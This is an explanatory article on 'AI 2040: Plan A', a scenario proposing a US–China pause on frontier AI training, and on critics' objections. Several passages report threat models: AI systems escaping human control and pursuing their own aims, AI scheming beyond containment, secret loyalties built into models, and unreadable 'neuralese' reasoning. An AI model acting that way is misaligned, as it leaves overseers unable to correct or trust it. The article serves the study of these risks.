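# The US–China pause on frontier AI research proposed in AI 2040: Plan A

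## What is AI 2040: Plan A, and why does it call for a pause?

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy proposal in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts the development of artificial intelligence (AI), published it on July 9, 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree to temporarily stop training more capable AI and then resume under joint rules. The aim is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task, until 2040. On the authors' default timeline, it would arrive around 2030.

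The title page of *AI 2040* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, though many of the core ideas and much of the main text came from Kokotajlo. Press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, which published the work. Dean led the research on verification, and Halstead modeled how far a secret AI project could get. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote some passages but stayed off the author list, partly so he could discuss the result more freely.

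The PDF is 90 pages long. Its chapters go year by year from 2027, with titles such as "AI on the Ballot" (2028) and "Choose a Path" (2029). More than a dozen supplements cover the technical details, from inspecting data centers to governing outer space. The authors keep revising it, so figures differ between versions. At launch, for example, Alexander reported that the scenario's "citizen's dividend", a yearly payment to Americans out of AI wealth, would start at $25,000 in 2033. By October, Hamamoto found that it started at $45,000 in 2032.

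Plan A is the sequel to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario the group published in April 2025 as a prediction, saying that they were recommending nothing. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The plot then splits into a "race" ending, in which humanity dies out, and a "slowdown" ending that turns out better. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). After the date in the title caused some confusion, the group added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. Hamamoto gives Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and his co-authors' as 2031 to 2035. Plan A responds to a common complaint that *AI 2027* frightened people without telling them what to do.

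### A recommendation that contains predictions

In its launch post for *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project explains that "Plan A" stands for what it thinks should happen. The post is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

The authors distinguish the scenario's recommendations from its predictions. AI 2040: Plan A recommends that Washington propose the deal and carry it through, and predicts what would follow once the deal is in force. For example, the economy in the scenario grows by about half in a single year, and the authors expect something like that if their plan is followed. They don't predict that the deal will be signed, and their estimates of the chance that Plan A happens at all range from 3 to 15 percent.

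AI 2040: Plan A presents policy as fiction to apply a test its authors call scenario scrutiny. A writer supposes that a government adopts a proposal, then describes step by step what each country, company and official would plausibly do. If the story can't reach a good ending without somebody behaving absurdly, the proposal is flawed. The AI Futures Project thinks that most AI policy proposals would fail this test, and that people rarely run it because it is most likely to embarrass their own side.

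The test changed Plan A. In an early draft, the two countries agreed to a pause before either had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. The team then noticed that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not yet exist. It therefore added a crash program for verification to the earlier years of the story, and changed its own real-world priorities too.

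A day after the launch, Larsen (2026) complained in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that rival proposals stay abstract enough to fit many futures, so nobody has explored their trade-offs in even one. That criticism seems fair, but a scenario that works from beginning to end shows only that a plan is coherent along one path, and is little evidence of how likely that path is. Larsen proposes writing more scenarios, including some for plans that compete with his own.

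Unlike an ordinary forecast, *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that America makes only good choices. Everybody else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit (Alexander, 2026, *Introducing Plan A*). China therefore needs its own reasons to sign the deal, and the deal has to survive even if China cheats as hard as it can. The scenario tests whether wise American policy would be enough, not whether America would adopt it. The later chapters rely heavily on the assumption of good choices, because the country has to make one large reform after another. Alexander grants that readers may doubt the political will for this, and offers the excuse that trustworthy AI forecasters will by then be advising voters and politicians.

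Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticize drafts, thinks the format is misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, relays his objection that the scenario is an "optimistic forecast" and readers can't easily tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, the scenario ends with humanity handing a large share of control to AI systems in 2040, which could be the date the authors would choose or just the latest one they could make believable. Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too, although the title doesn't suggest this. Ngo also advised them to remove the dates, because 2040 is what most people will remember.

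Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz adds that a story has to choose one path out of many, and that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates. Both points have some force, but Ngo's objection still holds for the main text. The supplement helps only people who read it, and the 90-page main text presents hopes and forecasts in the same narrative voice.

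### Training, compute and other basic terms

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers, using thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do both jobs, so a government that wants to stop training without shutting down AI services needs a way to tell the two apart.

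Compute is the computing power of these chips. The scenario measures it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Hamamoto puts the price of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about $100 million. AI can improve through more compute or through software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability out of the same chips.

Alignment means getting an AI system's goals and behavior to match what people want. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems do AI research.

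Software progress depends partly on chips, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Larsen gives the team's best guess that with a tenth of the research compute, an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. This estimate matters because if researchers could do nearly as well with far fewer chips, controlling chips would do very little to delay an intelligence explosion.

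### The argument for slowing down

The authors begin from what the AI companies say they are trying to do. They expect the companies to succeed in building smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. On the way there, AI learns to do the programming that AI research requires, and then the research as well. From that point each improvement speeds up the work on the next one. Hamamoto reproduces the timeline from the branch of the scenario in which nobody slows down:

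| Date | Milestone | Speed of AI software research, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | AI automates coding | 5 times |
| Mid-2030 | AI surpasses human AI researchers | 25 times |
| Late 2030 | AI outperforms top experts generally | 250 times |
| Late 2030 | AI becomes superintelligent at AI research | 2,000 times |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times |

The launch post rounds this to 2030. The year comes from Larsen, who at the start of the project gave roughly even odds that things would move that fast or faster. The date may already be later than it should be, because in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for an AI that surpasses human researchers to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

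They made the change because METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. So AI is already accelerating AI research considerably. But a doubling is still far short of the lower rows of the table, which remain an extrapolation.

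Another argument for a pause is that safety work will not keep up. The AI Futures Project writes that the industry expects to work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly" and has no adequate plan. According to Alexander, methods that more or less work on today's systems could fail on more capable AI, which acts more independently and can scheme more coherently. It also has more options that nothing in its training resembled, and may be clever enough to draw strange lessons from that training. Alexander thinks that, with enough care, people could keep an AI as able as a top human expert inside a guarded data center and get useful work out of it, but that the same measures would not hold a superintelligence, which the table shows arriving only months later.

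Plan A counts on AI to speed up safety research as well. But the researchers would be relying on systems that might not be trustworthy, and they would need time to check the work. In Lifland's rough estimates for the scenario, a full-speed race allows about 200 researcher-years of safety work, compared with a million under Plan A.

*AI 2040: Plan A* expresses doubt that whoever leads the race will have much of a lead, or will choose to use it to be cautious. In the story, American officials come to see that they have lost control of events, but their analysts keep warning that if the United States slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. Beijing has the same worry about the United States. Both governments could prefer that everyone slow down, yet still judge that slowing down alone would be worse than racing. They lack a way to slow down together. Ajeya Cotra, in *total research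 transparency would be nice*, describes Plan A as fundamentally an arms control deal, which gives each country time to work on safety without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

Ngo also doubts this part of the argument. He expects AI to disrupt both countries well before superintelligence, making their governments cautious for domestic reasons. According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replies that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so a proposal has to start from that view. That is a good reason to write the scenario this way, but it doesn't show that the two governments would race to the end.

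If they did, the authors fear it could lead to two outcomes. One is loss of control: AI systems pursue their own aims, people can no longer stop them, and humanity may die out. As a group, the authors expect this from a race at close to full speed, though one of the six puts the chance nearer 40 percent.

The other danger is concentration of power. If a company did align its AI, a handful of people, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. Better alignment research can't remove this danger, because the AI would be doing what the people controlling it wanted. This is one reason Plan A combines the pause with total research transparency, the rule that frontier research and training methods are open to all, though model weights are not. Open methods let dozens of companies catch up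 and make it harder for anyone to build a secret loyalty into a model.

Less drastic worries include mass unemployment and governments having no time to make policy. Larsen told Axios that the changes should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

The case for the pause depends on superintelligence being both near and enormously powerful, and many people accept neither. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, found the whole website so implausible that he was unsure where to start. He saw an "epistemic chasm" between people who equate superintelligence with near-omnipotence and people like himself. Ngo argues that AI's test results have improved much faster than its effects on the world have grown, and he sees no good reason to assume that this gap will suddenly close. The plan's defenders accept that it depends on these assumptions. Mowshowitz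 says that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, and Alexander writes that if AI is going to bring only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". Plan A does not seek less technology in the long run, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

### The plan in outline

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors to their data centers and halt all new training runs. Existing models keep running during this first pause. Most other countries join, forming the Consortium, which lets training resume in 2030. By then almost all research is public, the chips are in licensed data centers ("whitesites") that the other side's auditors may inspect, and a cap on AI capability rises at the same rate for both countries. Each country also builds its new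 data centers where its rival could reach them, so that both would lose the machines if the deal collapsed. AI 2040: Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction." In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the second pause begins. Researchers spend the next five years on alignment, with a great deal of AI help, and in 2040 regulators let development continue toward superintelligence.

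## Why would the United States and China agree to it?

In *AI 2040*, the deal follows two years in which AI unsettles people well outside the industry. AI starts to change white-collar work in 2027, and the United States adopts a transparency act, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. Jobs disappear, and Congress begins to ask who controls these systems. The president and a few chief executives have most of the control.

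A series of new AI capabilities alarms the government too. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls these "Mythos moments", after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew a response from the White House in 2026.

AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the president has to choose a course. AI 2040: Plan A describes five options. The president could negotiate a slowdown with China (Plan A), sabotage rival projects to gain time (Plan B), use up America's lead by moving more cautiously (Plan C), race (Plan D) or try to shut down frontier AI altogether (Plan S). The president picks Plan A, and China agrees. By 2030 the inspectors, the licensed data centers and the joint rules are in place.

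Both governments would commit to stopping training before they had settled most of the terms, including the rules for resuming it. *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the scenario, describes a long period of negotiations between the start of the pause and the return to training.

Kokotajlo pictures hundreds of Chinese and American officials dealing with each other constantly, rather than one big treaty. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarized for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, he compared the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout, yet their staffs talked constantly about who would attack where and who would supply what. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States,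 so nobody had to persuade either ally that the enemy existed, whereas most of the effort in reaching an AI deal would go into persuading both governments that the danger is real.

### What Washington would gain

Plan A rejects the claim that China won't slow down its AI development. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, which uses this claim to conclude that America can't slow down either. According to the argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can do so only if China does too.

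*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the common assumption that a joint pause could not serve each country's own interest. Much of the argument for that assumption is about one country pausing alone. For example, the paper cites a warning from AEI, an American think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which tests Plan A directly, finds that a country that holds back alone leaves itself exposed, but that both countries come out ahead if both hold back. The risk of catastrophe and the cost of development fall, while each country keeps its share of control. This result depends on the payoffs the paper assumes. An agreement also lasts only as long as each country could still respond to a secret advance by the other. Between equally capable countries, it fails if a short lead is enough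 to win.

That condition is awkward for Plan A, which also argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Plan A's solution is to leave any cheat with so few chips that building a secret lead would take years.

The United States would give up more than China, since it is ahead in AI. Kokotajlo cites nuclear nonproliferation as a case of a leading power restraining itself to get a deal, and he thinks the reasons for restraint are stronger with AI. He considers it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on their makers under current conditions, while a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident. He also argues that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics, whereas a president would struggle to use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States.

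The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a partial precedent for Plan A. It let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred other members from building any, whereas Plan A would have the United States let China, its main rival, catch up in AI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives Washington another reason to doubt the value of winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted America to build superintelligence first because he feared it could make totalitarian rule permanent. The paper accepts that danger but argues that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. It adds that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war while America was pulling ahead. If China might, a race is worth less to Washington than it appears, even with a good chance of finishing first.

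Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, slowing down alone is less dangerous than the analysts in his own scenario believe. But it would also give China less reason to sign an agreement, because the United States would no longer be extending its lead.

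### What Beijing would gain

China's side of the story was harder to write, because Plan A grants unusual wisdom only to America. In the scenario, Chinese leaders share many of the same worries: AI is moving too fast, it is disrupting society, and nobody can rule out human extinction. Plan A also projects that China will be losing in 2029, when the United States has better models and far more computing power, which keeps widening its lead. A ceiling on capability that rises at the same rate for both countries would give China a tie instead of a likely defeat.

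Recent evidence suggests that people close to the Chinese leadership share the fear. In November 2026, days before Trump said that he and Xi would pursue "joint guardrails" for AI, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned about an "intelligence explosion". It wrote that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the article did not call for slowing down, and some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

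China's AI companies seem less worried. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to have come to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. A guaranteed tie in the race to superintelligence is worth little to someone who doesn't expect anybody to reach it.

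According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the FAQ for *AI 2040: Plan A* suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet appreciate what superintelligence would mean and will revise its position once the stakes become clear. Friedman objects that this treats a disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international consortium. The consortium would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and weaken the Party's control, and the Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

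Friedman also questions the scenario's claim that power would not "concentrate by default" in China's hands. AI could give the Party-state much more power within China, even if the claim is true of power between countries. Kokotajlo's warning that superintelligence might end democracy gives American politicians a reason to want the deal, but China's signatories have no obvious equivalent.

China may also not think it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that America leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, and says it also leads in space launches and commercial jets. China leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, rare earths, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The post's author is unsure whether the eight-month lead will grow, whether it would bring across-the-board dominance, and whether Beijing would recognize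 that dominance as it approached. A rising and confident China would have to change its mind within a few years before it accepted such invasive inspections.

Kokotajlo replied that the argument would be significantly weaker if China caught up or didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But in that case, he said, the United States would be more interested in a deal, because whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want one.

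That is true, but both countries have to agree to the deal. If China catches up, the United States will want the deal more, but China will lose the motive that the scenario gives it. Kokotajlo's point helps the plan only if the leading country also wants the deal, because it fears its own AI or isn't confident of staying ahead.

### How far behind is China?

The gap in models is modest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. This is close to the LessWrong post's estimate of eight months. Because Epoch AI's figure is an average over several years, it does not show whether China is catching up.

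How much a lead of seven or eight months matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. On the scenario's default timeline, if China were eight months behind, it would only just have automated AI research when the United States had superintelligence. If progress continued at its present pace, the same lag would mean a much smaller gap in capability.

AI 2040: Plan A predicts that America's advantage in computing power will widen its lead over China in AI. So far, China has stayed within months of the frontier despite American attempts to deny it chips, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that China learns a lot from American work. An intelligence explosion could break that pattern, because AI systems would do the research and they need chips to run. Larsen estimates that if China had a tenth of America's research compute, an intelligence explosion that took America one year would take China about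 six years, unless it could copy or steal the results.

However, Chinese leaders would have to believe this forecast before seeing it happen. So far, they have seen China stay a few months behind the United States for years.

### Could both sides accept the same terms?

Even if both governments were frightened, they would still have to agree on what each side gets. Friedman thinks Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a workable bargain. To attract China, the plan offers American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If America kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment.

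In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports similar doubts from two online commentators. Yishan thinks China might accept equality in AI but would refuse any deal that locks in American superiority. Prakash agrees and adds that America will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that if Yishan is right, the two sides probably couldn't agree on terms unless America got a lot of other things in return or the situation became desperate.

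Agreement is difficult partly because the two countries have to decide what equality means. Plan A puts the same ceiling on both countries' models, but a country with more chips can run more copies of an equally capable model. The scenario rebalances other things, such as each country's share of the world's robots, to try to offset this advantage.

In a simple bargaining model, racing ends in disaster with probability *p*, leaving both countries with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner takes everything, and America wins with probability *q*, so racing is worth (1 − *p*) × *q* to Washington. A deal carries a smaller risk of disaster, *r*, and gives America a share *s* of control over the future, so it is worth (1 − *r*) × *s*. Washington should sign if the deal is worth more than the race. Beijing makes the same calculation with its own chance of winning and the remaining share, 1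 − *s*.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, which is the value used here for *r*. The other numbers below are illustrative, including the 80 percent chance that Washington gives itself of winning a race that doesn't end in disaster.

| Chance that racing ends in disaster | Smallest US share that Washington accepts | Largest US share that Beijing accepts if it puts its own chance of winning at 20 percent | Largest US share that Beijing accepts if it puts its own chance of winning at 50 percent |
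|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 47 percent | 88 percent | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 75 percent | 81 percent | 53 percent |

If both governments think racing carries a 50 percent risk of disaster, they can agree on an equal split, even if both are optimistic about winning. If they put the risk at 20 percent, Washington rejects an equal split. At that level of risk, no split works if Beijing rates its chances of winning as even, because Washington demands at least 75 percent and Beijing concedes at most 53 percent. On these assumptions, Washington accepts an equal split only if it puts the risk at about 47 percent or higher. Most of the people who wrote the scenario would easily accept that estimate, since they expect a full-speed race to end badly, but it is a lot to ask of anyone who doesn't share their view.

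Real governments can't divide up the future so neatly, and leaders who care about being ahead for its own sake would be harder to satisfy. Still, based on these numbers, whether the deal is politically realistic seems to depend largely on how dangerous the race is. Beijing's confidence also matters a great deal, because the less it believes it is losing, the better the terms it will hold out for.

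Mowshowitz expects both sides to agree on terms if they come to see the danger. He argues that they would both gain a lot from a deal at this level of AI capability, and that governments have often signed agreements whose concessions looked impossible until the last moment. He compares the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions in cash.

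The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that today's hostility rules out a deal. It is little help in judging how likely a deal is, since plenty of agreements that looked impossible never happened. Governments acted in 2020 because people were already dying. For Plan A to happen, two rival governments would have to become frightened of AI at about the same time, and early enough for a pause to help.

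Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about AI choose a set of triggers in advance, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a super-pandemic, and promise to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Skeptics could make this promise because they don't expect the triggers to occur. Buterin was thinking of the public debate about AI, but two governments with different expectations could do the same. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that people would keep the promise, because they have already rushed past several things that once seemed like obvious red lines.

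The LessWrong post also argues that the deal would replace a vague, uncertain risk from AI with a definite one, since each country's main rival could wreck its data centers. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that happens, and the author expects this to put governments off signing. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and that the team would gladly adopt a better design. That defends the deal as policy, but a cautious leader could still refuse to sign until the plan included a dispute procedure.

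### A president can't do it alone

Friedman also criticizes how the scenario handles American government. In the scenario, the president chooses a strategy, then quickly gets AI companies to comply, reorganizes the country's data centers and binds the United States to a long international regime. Friedman argues that an election mandate doesn't give a president the administrative means to do this. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear property and constitutional claims. State governments influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

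He argues that Plan A would require each country to have the other's strengths as well as its own. China is good at directing companies and mobilizing industry, but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to the military. The United States has strong legal institutions and private expertise, but is much less able to move firms and infrastructure quickly.

The scenario explains much of the agreement by assuming that America makes only good choices, but anyone trying to carry out the plan couldn't rely on that assumption. Alexander gives a more practical answer for chips. Washington already restricts who may buy advanced chips, so the deal would tighten existing controls and let China take part in the auditing. This answer doesn't extend to making companies publish their research, because Washington has no comparable system for that.

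American attitudes toward China are another obstacle. Poplicola, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, says the scenario underestimates how many Americans see Chinese authoritarianism as the real existential threat. A president would have to tell those voters that the United States was helping China catch up.

Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions either side could reverse, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. This approach looks much easier to agree to than Plan A, but it would take time. Plan A proposes a sweeping deal because its authors expect there to be very little time.

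### Why the AI companies would resist

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI understand the danger of AI and carry on anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than a rival executive or Xi Jinping and would rather hold the power himself. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to support a plan that spreads the technology among dozens of companies.

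The plan would also hurt AI companies commercially. Kokotajlo says they guard their research to stay competitive and protect their public image, and total research transparency would end that. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, many firms sell roughly equivalent AI under strict disclosure rules, which he compares to ingredient labels on food. That may be good for customers and for safety, but the top companies would lose the technical lead they have spent so much on.

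AI companies' resistance may be weaker than *AI 2040: Plan A* assumed in July 2026. Two months later, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. An executive, like a government, may well want everyone to slow down because nobody wants to stop first. But Plan A would require much more than a slowdown, and a company that supported a pause that preserved its lead could still fight one that made it give its methods away.

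### The other countries in the chip supply chain

According to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the rest of the world would probably agree to the pause fairly easily. In Alexander's account, other countries follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. They become observers but don't get a real vote. He doesn't think their agreement is strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI on its own.

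Kokotajlo describes an agreement that would begin with the United States and China but eventually include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and could check what the others were doing.

Controlling the chip supply depends heavily on some of these countries. Alexander says the important companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print these chips, Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and materials, and South Korean firms make much of the memory.

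Friedman thinks these governments would use that position to bargain, perhaps for security guarantees, exemptions, access to technology or a bigger share of the profits. He rejects Plan A's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". There is some evidence for both views. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China under American pressure, so Washington can influence them. But those restrictions were meant to help keep China behind, and Plan A would require the two countries to help China catch up.

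Taiwan is the most delicate case. China claims the island as its own territory, and the plan would have Beijing and Washington jointly supervise the island's most valuable industry. Taiwan's obvious request in return would be an American security guarantee, which Beijing would be very reluctant to accept.

The United States and China can't win other countries' goodwill just by giving them all a vote. Many of the countries that matter most are democracies allied with the United States, and the LessWrong post's author expects China to object to any arrangement in which those allies could outvote it. Countries that host the deal's deliberately vulnerable data centers, such as Canada and Mongolia, would also have their own demands.

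## What exactly is paused, and for how long?

Plan A includes two pauses, though it is easy to mistake them for one long freeze. In the scenario, training stops worldwide for about a year and then restarts. AI reaches the level of the best human experts by 2035, and a second, longer pause begins only then. When Plan A came out, Mowshowitz predicted that most people would not read it and would reduce it to a few sentences, starting with the claim that we should slow down AI development and ending with the claim that things would still happen very fast.

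| Phase | What the rules forbid | What they allow | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause, around 2030 | All new training runs | Running existing models, commercial use, safety research, building data centers | Agreement on rules for training |
| Rising ceiling, early 2030s to about 2035 | Models above the current capability ceiling, and algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous | Training below the ceiling in licensed data centers, commercial use, rapid growth in chips | AI reaches the level of top human experts |
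| Second pause, about 2035 to 2040 | AI more capable than top human experts | Running huge numbers of expert-level AIs, commercial use, alignment research, slower growth in chips | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned |
| Handover, about 2040 | Superintelligence without an alignment method that would work for it | Further development once such a method exists | Superintelligence |

Accounts of the plan give different lengths for the pause, partly because they describe different parts of this timetable. Semafor reported that the plan pauses development for "a couple of years", which is longer than the first pause and shorter than the second. Larsen has described Plan A as scaling AI up quickly and only then pausing, which matches the second pause but leaves out the first.

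Even the second pause has no agreed length. It lasts five years in the scenario, while Alexander gives it about ten in *Introducing Plan A*. In a reply to a skeptic under its launch post, the AI Futures Project suggested that researchers might solve alignment adequately within a couple of years. These are guesses about how long the research will take, and the plan doesn't commit anyone to a date.

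### The first pause

During the first pause, governments would probably use technical checks to confirm that data centers are only running finished models, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest. Companies could still sell access to their models and build products with them, and research on aligning and controlling AI would continue. Taken literally, though, the ban would stop a company from retraining a model it already sells, even to fix a fault.

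The pause would disrupt the industry a great deal. The AI Futures Project says the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. Much of that work involves training, so companies would have to find another use for the chips or leave them idle.

The pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before superintelligence would arrive on the scenario's racing timeline. In the scenario, training resumes later that year, while Alexander dates the renewed push to the early 2030s. But the pause ends when governments agree on rules for training, so slow negotiations would prolong it.

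AI could still become more useful during the pause. One reader of the launch post pointed out that companies would keep making their models cheaper to run and improving the software that lets the models use tools, and that academics would keep doing research because their careers depend on it. The reader feared that progress would surge as soon as the pause ended, when companies could train new models using everything people had learned in the meantime.

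Plan A guards against such a surge mainly through the rules that follow the pause. New models have to stay below a ceiling, so companies can't use everything they have learned to build the most capable model possible.

### The rising ceiling

When training resumes, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models in monitored data centers. The United States and China limit how capable these models can be and raise the limit together, at the same rate. People anywhere can use the resulting AI.

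The ceiling delays superintelligence by much more than the first pause does. Under the plan, AI reaches top experts' level in 2035, about five years later than if nobody slowed down. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would ban rapid intelligence explosions so that progress continues at "a more historic pace". So progress in the early 2030s should still feel fast, perhaps as fast as in recent years.

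Alexander describes the aim as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety. He thinks that going too slowly has dangers of its own:

- The agreement could collapse. The main US–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by his count.
- A secret project could use hidden chips to catch up.
- Chips and algorithms could improve until a university could train a dangerous AI on its own hardware. Inspecting large data centers would then no longer be enough.
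- A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while the world waits for AI that might have helped prevent it.

Alexander concludes that the countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. This is why Plan A calls for using expert-level AI to help with alignment research while the deal still holds, instead of extending the first pause until somebody solves alignment.

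A ceiling on capability is harder to enforce than a ban on training, because inspectors need good tests to measure how capable a model is, whereas under a ban they only have to check whether a training run is happening. One critic of the launch post imagines an Indian company releasing a model that seems subtly smarter than its rivals, although the standard benchmarks don't show it. By the time foreign regulators have discussed it with India, other companies have copied the technique. AI everywhere is then more capable than the governments intended, even though nobody has openly broken the rules.

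### Why slow down software and let computing power grow?

Plan A slows software progress much more than the growth of computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, quotes the growth rates from one of the scenario's supplements. Computing power grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by about 25 to 100 percent a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. Davidson calculates that the world's computing power would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

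Plan A justifies this approach by the difference between chips, which are physical objects, and algorithms, which are information. A large data center needs buildings, machinery and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide, and governments can inspect it, switch it off or destroy it. But nobody can make people forget an algorithm once they know how it works.

The difference between scaling up computing power and improving algorithms matters most if someone is running a secret project. A training run that needs millions of chips is little use to a group with far fewer, but a more efficient algorithm could help that group a lot. The AI Futures Project says that keeping algorithmic progress away from secret projects is one of its main reasons for preferring to scale up computing power.

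The plan treats software progress differently depending on how easily it spreads. A new model architecture can spread in a single paper, but a huge library of training exercises is harder to pass on, and so is software that works well only on particular chips. Regulators would steer companies toward improvements that don't spread easily. AI 2040: Plan A accepts that some other algorithmic progress will continue, because alignment research is bound to produce some as a side effect.

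Scaling up computing power may also produce AI that is easier to supervise. With enough chips, companies could run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people and other AIs can read. Smaller models might need to reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that humans can't directly understand, to match them. Davidson, who criticizes this part of the plan, agrees that scaling up computing power is probably safer than relying on better software.

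### Would openness reduce the incentive to find better algorithms?

Companies spend heavily on research into algorithms partly because a secret improvement gives them an advantage over competitors. If they had to publish every improvement, competitors could use it too, so companies would have less reason to fund the research. The AI Futures Project considers this weaker incentive a benefit.

But people also do research for reasons other than secrecy and profit. A critic of the launch post argues that most advances in AI came from researchers who gave their ideas away. For example, Google published the paper introducing the transformer, the model design that OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success on. Scientists often want their colleagues to read their work, so a rule requiring publication could make a company more attractive to them. A company might also profit from using an idea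 first, even if its rivals can soon copy it.

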